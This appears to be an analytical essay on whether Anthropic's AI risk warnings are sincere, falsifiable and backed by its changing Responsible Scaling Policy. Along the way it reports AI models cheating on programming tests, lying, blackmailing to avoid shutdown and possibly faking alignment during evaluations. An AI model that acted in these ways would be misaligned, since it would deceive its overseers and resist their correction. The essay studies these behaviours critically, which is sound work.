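Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harms of current systems, including chatbots' everyday errors. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malicious software, and cybersecurity researchers say someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business".

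Apart from any value as advertising, warnings that place the serious danger in future models can let a company sell its present one with a clear conscience. *Core views* said in 2023 that existing systems posed no imminent concern. A safety policy built around catastrophic thresholds does little about a chatbot that gives somebody bad medical advice, and a promise to be careful later doesn't help the people such errors hurt.

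Survey experiments provide evidence against a stronger claim, that talk of extinction makes the public forget about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The finding doesn't address Khlaaf's argument, which is about where a company puts its effort. Clark's speech partly addresses it, since he told listeners who were anxious about jobs, mental health or child safety to force companies to collect and share data on those too, although inviting that pressure demands less of a company than sharing the data voluntarily.

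Khlaaf's examples also show that present and catastrophic harms overlap. Stealing government data with Claude is a present harm, and it uses the abilities that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview. Fixing ordinary misuse would be good practice for preventing catastrophes, and a company that neglected ordinary misuse would give people reason to doubt that it could prevent them.

### Sincere and profitable at once

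Defenders can answer all these charges by saying that a warning can be both sincere and profitable. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning about superintelligence long before anyone had a chatbot to sell, so the fear can't have begun as a sales technique.

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he also thinks that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that every proposal in the September essay on slowing down benefits Anthropic. One of those proposals would have outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that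 those supervisors have power because the law puts them there. Evaluators invited by a company may come to depend on it for their pay, or apply for its much better-paid jobs.

Warnings about AI can help a company's business without anyone lying. People who are too optimistic about alignment are more likely to start AI companies. Similarly, founders who think the danger is great enough to require their company, but small enough for it to handle, are more likely to attract staff and money. After ten years, the founders still in business will sincerely hold the beliefs that helped their companies succeed.

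A warning alone is weak evidence of a company's motive. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical (the numbers here are invented). If a sincere company would issue warnings 90% of the time and a cynical one 80% of the time, because warnings are good for business, then hearing one raises the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to about 53%. But if a sincere company would back a rule that badly hurt its own business 60% of the time, and a cynical one 10% of the time, then seeing a company back such a rule raises the chance from 50% to about 86%.

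The useful evidence is therefore how a company acts when its warnings conflict with its interests. For example, it could support a law that its own models might fail, or publish embarrassing test results before a big sale. By this standard, Anthropic's delay of its next training run counts in its favour, and the leaked bill counts against it. Karpf proposes a weaker test when he says that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay going public. Amodei would also sell shares if his warnings were sincere and he believed that the careful company needs money to stay ahead.

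Even if readers could tell for certain whether AI companies believe their own warnings, they still wouldn't know how dangerous AI is. The companies could be sincerely mistaken, or they could be right about a danger they only talk about for commercial reasons. It makes sense to rely on people who don't profit from the answer, such as government testers and academics, for evidence about the danger.

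### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, critics of nearly every kind signed a short text called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI might concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to oppose what it describes as a reckless bid for power that the company justifies by appealing to the common good.

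The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organized it. In 2023 the center had published a one-sentence statement, signed by Amodei and Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center complained of a "disconnect" between Anthropic's branding and its conduct.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out the centre's charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it as a core advantage in its prospectus to investors, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The centre has a reasonable case on the third charge. Anthropic got SB 1047 softened and circulated a federal draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though it also ended up more favourable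 to SB 1047 than its largest rivals were. The centre isn't a neutral judge of the SB 1047 episode, since its advocacy arm had co-sponsored the bill.

Nate Soares and Mikhail Samin signed, as did leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc and wants developers to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that depends on open models. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the head of the Authors Guild. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said in a statement that the signatories disagree on almost everything but are all wary of any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good".

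The wording made this alliance possible. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, but not whether the warning is true. People who believe the warning can sign because they think the company is racing toward a disaster, while people who think it's nonsense can sign because they think the company is using a scare story to gather power. Both can object to one company deciding that it should lead. The statement also doesn't say what Anthropic should do instead. Any answer would probably have split the coalition, since Soares wants far less AI development and Verdon wants far more. The breadth of the list is impressive as a judgement on Anthropic's conduct, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

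Investors were not put off. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most of any stock market launch, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei's second essay on pacing, published later that month, restates the strategy that the signatories reject.

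## Can the position be shown to be wrong?

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic's conduct has already discredited the company's position. Another complaint is that nothing could discredit it. If Anthropic tests a new model and catches it deceiving people, that suggests AI is dangerous and the world needs a careful developer. If the model passes the test, that suggests the careful developer's methods work. Anthropic can treat either result as a reason to build the next model.

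### Who has made this charge

No critic seems to have published the whole charge in that form, but several have published parts of it. The closest version is a comment in Anthropic's LessWrong thread, replying to Olah's remark that the company's views averaged out to a uniform prior. The critic wrote that Anthropic was, on a charitable reading, taking every view seriously, but that on an uncharitable one the prior left it enough "wiggle room" to conclude that "actually scaling is good" whatever anyone argued, because it could always appeal to a different scenario. It could say that if alignment is easy, building is fairly safe; if it is moderately hard, researchers need big models to solve it; and if it is hopeless, somebody needs big models to prove that and sound the alarm. The critic found the last argument especially weak, because a world where the alarm comes in time looks much like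 one where it comes too late.

*Anthropic and Dario's dream*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, argues that Anthropic is honest but badly wrong about how hard the problem is. The author fears that after a serious warning shot the company would call for more safety evaluations and go on scaling. Good results wouldn't reassure the author much, because Anthropic's methods might remove small misbehaviours and leave a deeper problem in place. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is more cynical. After Coxon's resignation and a company report on people misusing Claude, he wrote that none of this was a plot twist and called it "the product."

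People who want less alarm about AI make a similar complaint. The investment firm Pebblebed calls worries about strong AI "at best not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures". It jokes that the only sure conclusion is "the need to generously fund further AI safety research".

The charge is easy to overstate. Under the rules of probability, if one test result makes a claim more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. But "AI is dangerous" and "our methods work" are different claims, so a failed test can support the first and a passed test can support the second without any error in reasoning. Even statements that sound contradictory may be consistent. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* quotes two lines from Anthropic's 303-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describe it as the "best-aligned model that we have released to date" and its overall risk as "very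 low, but higher than for previous models". Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage when it does. The new model is better aligned, but its expected harm is 50% higher.

The problem is in what Anthropic does after each result, not in what it believes. It does the same thing every time and hasn't said which result would make it do something else. Olah quoted a colleague's joke about how the research proceeds: "First we tried the dumbest way to solve alignment (prompting)", then the second dumbest, and so on. That is a sensible way to do research, but it makes each failure a reason to try the next method, and Olah didn't say which method would be the last.

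### Popper's criterion, and why plans are different

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far starlight would bend as it passed the Sun. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 and could have found that the theory was wrong.

Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits both men equally well, neither is evidence for it. The charge against Anthropic has the same structure, because it fits a failed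 test and a passed test equally well.

But Popper proposed falsifiability as a criterion for theories, and "build carefully and test as you go" is a plan, so it is neither true nor false. A plan may be sensible across a range of forecasts, just as someone may sensibly take an umbrella whether the chance of rain is 40% or 80%. Anthropic chose a portfolio of research because it should be useful in very different worlds, so it isn't damning that the plan would still make sense given a lot of different evidence.

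Still, a reasonable person drops a precaution when the risk is low enough. A plan responds to evidence if it depends on factual claims that could fail, and if somebody has worked out which failures would change it. Anthropic's plan does depend on such claims, but it largely fails the second condition.

### The claims inside the plan

Anthropic's 2023 statement and Amodei's later essays depend on at least six claims about the world. All of them could be false.

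| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving quickly as developers use more computing power | Progress stalls while spending goes on rising | Strongly in favour |
| The most serious safety problems appear only near human level | Researchers find and fix the same problems in much weaker models | Mixed |
| Safety methods keep up as models improve | Methods that worked on one generation fail on the next | Good where people can check a model's work, poor where they can't |
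| Interpretability can tell a safe model from one that is pretending | The tools miss bad goals that researchers planted on purpose | Too early to say |
| A careful company makes its rivals safer | Rivals speed up and ignore its safeguards | Mixed |
| The company would recognize a hopeless situation and stop | It meets a condition for stopping and carries on | Depends on its record |

Anthropic's claim about progress could have been proved wrong. The company recalled that in 2019 its founders thought AI might run into several "walls", among them logical reasoning, long-term memory and combining text with images. By 2023 AI had got past some of these, and Anthropic predicted that progress would continue, which it has. Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, went from writing little of his field's research code at the start of 2025 to writing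 nearly all of it a year later. If models had stalled, the failure would have been obvious to everyone, and Anthropic would have lost much of its reason to exist.

The claim that researchers need near-human-level systems is harder to judge. Much of the evidence of misalignment comes from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Researchers can measure success and failure in these settings, according to Transformer. Evan Hubinger thinks they can probably now use model organisms to study the problem that worries him most before it arises in practice. If he is right, researchers can learn how a dangerous system goes wrong without building it, though they still need fairly capable models.

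Interpretability matters most to the charge, because Anthropic is relying on it to tell the best worlds from the worst. The company hoped it might one day allow something like a "code review" of a model, which would either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that there were none. That was still a long way off in September 2026, when Olson (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei had admitted researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Hubinger's reason to keep trying is that a more capable model can get better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that it gets better at not thinking about the pretence. An experimenter could check this by hiding bad goals in some models and asking a second team to find them without being told which models have them.

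### What test results do to beliefs

An example with invented numbers shows how evidence should change the beliefs of someone who starts out unsure. Suppose a person gives the optimistic scenario a probability of 0.30, the intermediate one 0.50 and the pessimistic one 0.20. Researchers then test a model for deception. The probability that the test finds deception is 0.2 if the optimistic scenario is true, 0.6 if the intermediate one is true and 0.8 if the pessimistic one is true.

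If the test reveals deception, multiplying each scenario's starting probability by the chance of that result under that scenario gives 0.06, 0.30 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives new probabilities of about 0.12, 0.58 and 0.31. The probability of the pessimistic scenario has risen from one in five to nearly one in three, and three more findings like this would raise it above one half.

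That assumes faults are detectable in bad worlds. Anthropic warns that the worst worlds may look like the best, so suppose the test reveals deception with probability 0.2 in the pessimistic world too. A clean result then has probability 0.8 in the optimistic world, 0.4 in the intermediate world and 0.8 in the pessimistic world, and it raises the probability of the pessimistic world from 0.20 to about 0.27.

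| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **If the worst worlds show their faults** | | | |
| One finding of deception | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Four independent findings | 0.003 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| One clean test | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| **If the worst worlds look like the best** | | | |
| One finding of deception | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
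| One clean test | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A very long run of clean tests | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

In the lower half of the table, catching a model in a lie makes the worst case slightly less likely, because in that case the model would probably have hidden the lie. A clean test makes only the middle scenario less likely. However many tests the model passes, the odds of the best scenario against the worst stay at their starting value of three to two.

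The four findings must also be "independent", meaning that they have separate causes. If the same flaw in training produced all of them, they would provide little more evidence than one would.

The evidence can change a person's beliefs a lot without necessarily changing what a company should do. In the earlier portfolio example, a careful developer did good on balance if 10*p* was greater than *hq*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and *h* is the harm, in percentage points, that the developer does in the pessimistic one. Before any test, *h* has to be below 25 to meet this condition, and after four findings of deception it has to be below about 8. Someone who thinks *h* is 3 will build in both cases and isn't being irrational, even though the findings have made the pessimistic scenario the most likely.

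But Anthropic also says that nobody should develop very advanced AI in a pessimistic world, so there must be some probability of that scenario at which it would stop. Suppose it would stop when the probability passes 50%. If models in bad worlds show their faults in tests, the fourth finding triggers the rule. If they behave like models in good worlds, nothing triggers it, because tests of behaviour can't raise the probability of the pessimistic scenario above 40%. If the limit were 25% instead, a single clean test would trigger the rule, and the company would have to stop because its model had behaved well.

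No company will do that, and perhaps none should. A stopping rule for such a world has to use a different kind of evidence. In the last row of the table, a long run of clean tests has left 60% on the optimistic scenario and 40% on the pessimistic one. At that point, a single result from even a mediocre interpretability tool is more informative than any number of good behavioural tests. Suppose the tool raises a false alarm 10% of the time in the optimistic world and catches a hidden bad goal 50% of the time in the pessimistic one. If it finds something, the probability of the pessimistic scenario rises to 77%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 27%.

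### Whether Anthropic's view has moved

Olah's 2023 chart uses a difficulty scale that runs from the steam engine to P versus NP, and shows where various groups think AI safety might fall on it. Anthropic's estimates covered a wide range. Readers have since disagreed over whether the scale measures total effort or the kind of problems engineers would face, so it's hard to say what result would prove a placement wrong.

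Hubinger wrote in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that he still held something close to the "Anthropic" view on the chart. He has also done what the company as a whole hasn't, and put numbers on particular dangers in advance. In a talk at the start of 2024 he named three ways in which a model might come to behave well for the wrong reasons:

- Training a large enough model to predict text might produce bad goals by itself. He gave this a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem.
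- Further training by reward might pick out a misaligned character from the many that the model can imitate (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward seeking power and resources (20–25%).

Nearly two years later, Hubinger cut his estimate for the first danger to 1–5%, because much larger models had still not developed goals of their own from prediction alone. He had expected this, so it was a fairly easy test. He had seen the second danger in real models, but only in forms that were easy to catch because the bad reasoning was written out. He thought the third had hardly begun, because developers weren't yet doing much training of that kind. If the three dangers are treated as independent (Hubinger doesn't say they are), his revision lowers the chance that at least one is catastrophic from about 32–43% to about 29–39%. He was willing to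 change his estimate, but most of his worry concerned things that nobody had yet been able to observe.

Leike's view changed more. In early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", and in a test most leading models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By January 2026 he thought the memo "didn't age well" and was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

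His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI system puts the model into a tempting situation and tries to get it to misbehave, and another judges the transcript. Over six months, Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to about zero. He called the measure very imperfect. He also listed as a failure his team's work on tasks whose results are hard to grade, which took up much of 2025 and made little progress.

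He also described something close to a test of the idea that good behaviour is an act. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being evaluated, and removed it. If the model had been behaving well only because it noticed evaluations, it should have behaved worse once it noticed them less. Instead, it behaved better. This is good evidence against the idea, but not conclusive, because Anthropic was presumably changing other things during the same training, and a model that hid its awareness would also look less aware. Still, the model could have behaved worse, which would have been very bad news.

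At least two senior researchers have changed their minds in response to evidence, one of them publicly and with numbers. The evidence first worried Leike and later reassured him. Anthropic released its most capable models to date in May, September and November of that year, both while he was worried and after he was reassured. This is the pattern critics describe, in which people change their beliefs but the company keeps building. Anthropic can reasonably answer that the faults of early 2025 were nowhere near catastrophic and that fixing them was the right response, but it could give the same answer the next time faults appear.

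Anthropic's leaders seem to have become more hopeful since 2023, when the company was officially uncertain. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* gives an outsider's reading of what they believe, beginning with the view that aligning superintelligence is "probably not that hard to navigate". In January 2026 Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". That doesn't quite contradict the pessimistic scenario, in which people can still survive by not building AI. In his November essay he went further, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adding in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

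This is Amodei's plainest promise to stop in his essays on pacing, and it gives a condition under which the position would be wrong. But the condition is weak because it depends on what the company believes, and the people who would have to form that belief have the most to lose from it. The word "possible" also makes the condition very hard to meet. Safe AI may be possible in principle and still be twenty years beyond what anybody knows how to do. Amodei could then truthfully say he believes safe AI is possible while his company built an unsafe one. As Leike wrote, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." The promise applies only if the problem has no solution, while most of the danger that Anthropic's own staff describe comes from a problem whose solution nobody has found yet.

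### The same charge against the people who want to stop

Some people who want faster AI progress say that the pessimists' beliefs are the unfalsifiable ones. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate work, and begin by noting that critics say their company will destroy the world.

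Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI system with present methods gives it strange preferences that nobody intended, and that a superintelligent system with such preferences would kill everyone in pursuing them. They count blackmail and cheating by today's models as signs of "alien drives". They give friendly behaviour little weight, because developers trained the models until they were friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it. They add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite isn't alien, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

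They compare the pessimists to someone who suspects that a colleague's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. A poisoner would behave just as nicely beforehand as an innocent colleague, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

Several readers on the EA Forum replied that logical arguments are evidence too. If there are good reasons to expect a behaviour only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones shows little. One complained that when researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour can happen. Another thought the alien preferences were a distraction, since an ordinary selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous enough. But one reader who had listened to both of the book's authors also wanted them to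 rely more on data.

The cookie example works because of its starting odds, as the invented numbers above show. Tests can't change those odds when a bad world and a good one would look alike. With the colleague, they stay at perhaps a million to one against poison. With AI, one person starts at a million to one and another at three to two, and a chatbot's friendliness won't bring them to agree. They have to argue about the starting odds, and that is a theoretical argument about whether training is more like evolution, which gave people desires that nobody could have predicted, or more like bringing up a child, which Barnett and colleagues consider much closer. It is fair to ask the pessimists for better theoretical arguments, but the friendliness of present models has not refuted the ones they have.

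The two sides disagree about one thing that people may be able to observe. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because the first system able to kill everyone can't be recalled. *Anthropic and Dario's dream* makes the same argument against Anthropic in particular, and concludes that learning as you go cannot work. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are powerful but not all-powerful. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that people could find and fix problems while AI was at about that level.

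Anthropic agrees with the pessimists that good behaviour may be misleading, but like the founders of Mechanize, it trusts repeated testing and repair. These views are consistent only if signs of danger appear while people can still act on them. Popper liked to say that science lets our theories die in our place. That would not hold if there were only one try, because the experiment that refuted Anthropic's theory would also kill the experimenters.

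### Conditions that somebody else could check

Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described Anthropic's original safety policy as a pledge to stop building if "they believe" that the tools exceed their ability to control them. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct a plan to race to the most capable AI that "it thinks it can control". Amodei's promise in November begins with "if we ever came to believe differently". In all three descriptions, whether Anthropic stops depends on its own opinion. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the version of the policy adopted in 2026, similarly concludes that "the central principle is trust", since the company can change the text at any time.

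Anthropic's employees face the same difficulty. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the EA Forum, asks them how likely they think it is that they live in one of the bad worlds, and how they would "learn, and update, and decide" to leave. An employee can answer privately by writing a list of events that would make them resign, but a company has to answer publicly if it wants outsiders to rely on the answer.

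Anthropic could do so by saying, before it trains a model, what it expects to find. It would give the probability of a given test result in each scenario, like the 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in the example. This would take very little effort and wouldn't commit the company to stopping, but it would prevent anyone from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. Anthropic came close to this idea in its 2023 statement, where it said it hoped to build "detailed quantitative models" of how dangerous tendencies grow with scale, so that it could anticipate them.

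A promise to stop would need to specify a result, a limit, an action and a date. For example, Anthropic might publish a rule that outside researchers will hide bad goals in ten copies of a model and mix them with ten normal copies. If the company's tools miss more than two of the ten altered copies, it won't train a more capable model until the tools do better on a fresh set. Anybody could tell whether Anthropic had passed this test. The numbers are invented, and a real test would need a lot of thought, since a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops on its own.

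An amateur has already written a rule of this kind for a related question. *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* is a prediction market where people bet play money on which of the three scenarios the company will endorse before 2030. A scenario wins only if an official statement expresses the equivalent of more than 80% confidence in it, and the person who decides has promised not to bet. In April 2025 the odds were 56% for intermediate, 11% for optimistic, 4% for pessimistic and 29% for no such statement. Few people had traded, so these odds mean little. The rule is more useful, and under it Amodei's belief that safe AI is possible wouldn't settle the question, because that belief fits two of the three scenarios.

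The market covers only what Anthropic will say. Judging whether the company is right takes someone who can see the evidence and doesn't lose money by reporting it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to let an independent organization evaluate its models' abilities and safety. It has since begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September, and his proposals for a law include them, along with audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These evaluators are the best candidates, but they would need to know in advance which result calls for a stop, and be free to publish their verdict before the company responds to it.

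Outside judges would also need their own methods. Leike hopes that AI systems will soon do most alignment research. A reader replied that models trained the same way will have the same blind spots, leaving nobody independent to catch the errors. An outside judge who mostly runs Anthropic's tests with Anthropic's models would likewise provide less of an independent check than it seems.

A company may fail to act on even a well-written condition. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that companies that promise to pause if others do would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. He writes, "That is not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on." The same is true of evidence about models. When a model leaves a security hole in some code, the hole may be deliberate or accidental, and staff who own shares will find it easier to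 believe that it was accidental.

Irving prefers a pause that one company begins by itself and ends if the others don't follow. During the pause, its researchers would move to alignment and product work, and nobody would lose their job. Such a pause would also be easier to start. Anthropic's case for building assumes that its rivals would carry on without it. A pause of a few months, with a published date for deciding whether it had worked, would be one of the few ways to test that assumption.

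Anthropic could object, correctly, that any strict rule will sometimes stop it unnecessarily, but one can estimate how often. With the interpretability tool in the example, a rule to stop whenever the tool finds something would halt the company 26% of the time, and about one in four of those halts would be a false alarm. The tool would also miss half of the truly bad cases. A company that finds these error rates too high can improve the tool before it trains the next model, or announce that it accepts a larger risk and explain why.

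## Whether the promised stopping points held

In March 2023, Anthropic said in *Core views* that it intended to make "externally legible commitments", ones outsiders could check, about safety standards for more capable models and evaluation by an independent organization. That September it adopted a written policy on when to hold back. It has since weakened its commitment on standards and strengthened the one on outside evaluation. In November 2026 it announced that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By then outsiders knew more about its progress than ever before, but the policy now required it to stop only if certain things were true of its rivals.

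### How the first policy worked

Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on the rules for biology laboratories, which are stricter for more dangerous germs. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matching a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give someone substantial help in making a biological weapon, and it required better defences against misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about such models.

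Anthropic was to test its models at set intervals as they became more capable. The tests had to leave a margin, so that the company would get a warning before a model reached the next level. The margin was a factor of six in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. After a warning, Anthropic had to prepare the next level's safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to pause development and deployment, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

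From the start, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. By 2025 it had widened this exception. If another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The exception got much less attention than the restrictions, but it meant that the early policy was never quite an unconditional promise to stop.

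### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic revised its scaling policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes. Some tightened the policy and others loosened it.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold; tested every six months instead of every three | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
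| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to hold back whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |
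| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; shared fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff | A duty to disclose when it redacts a public report |

Some of the loosening was sensible. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test for abilities that no model had, and a company learns nothing by sticking to a bad test. Anthropic was also fairly open about its lapses, and its website still lists how it fell short during the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and in one area used tests that it hadn't designed to give the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. Its decision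 to report even a three-day delay suggests that it regarded the policy as a rule. But it responded to the missing margin by dropping the requirement, on the grounds that the science wasn't good enough to meet it.

Version 2.2 is harder to defend. In it, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand, and later the same month it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was ordinary users tricking the model into helping them, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This may well be right, but Anthropic made the argument only days before it had to meet the standard.

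### The promise to stop alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its February 2026 rewrite. In the July 2026 version, it makes recommendations for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

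The text now has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for its advice to the industry. For AI that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to design new biological weapons, Anthropic advises every developer to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do.

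Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the AI research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

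These promises cover a race that Anthropic is clearly winning and a race in which everybody else is careful. They leave out a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. CA23 guesses that the company's lead is less than a month. If the lead is four weeks and a safeguard takes six months to build, the first promise would have Anthropic delay for about four weeks and then carry on without the safeguard.

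After the rewrite, some readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations, and in April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it could. Any company is free to pause, so the sentence was not a commitment outsiders could hold Anthropic to. Anthropic did, however, also write that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the critics' reading

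Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might find it impossible to meet the higher levels alone. The policy institute RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

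Anthropic's more general argument is that if one developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that it had not yet had to choose whether to pause in those conditions, but it thought the choice likely enough to give up the rule in advance. It said it could have kept the rule by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

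Karnofsky, who played a large part in the rewrite, defended it on LessWrong. He did not think Anthropic should stop alone while less careful companies carried on, and he didn't want the policy to imply that it would. He also worried that an unrealistic requirement puts pressure on the people applying it to decide that a model hasn't quite reached the threshold, or that the safeguards are just about good enough. He preferred a policy that let staff say openly that the risk was high.

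Karnofsky has identified a real problem, which is that a commitment to stop at a certain level of danger tempts a company to understate the danger. But people usually respond to that kind of temptation by keeping the limit and adding checks. Anthropic did add checks, in the form of risk reports and outside reviews, but it dropped the commitment at the same time.

Critics say Anthropic rewrote its policy when its models were about to trigger it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic agrees about the timing, since it wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. In its favour, it also published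 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read a draft of the new policy and told Time magazine that Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He liked the plan for more public reporting but worried that, without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually without anyone ever raising the alarm.

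### What METR found

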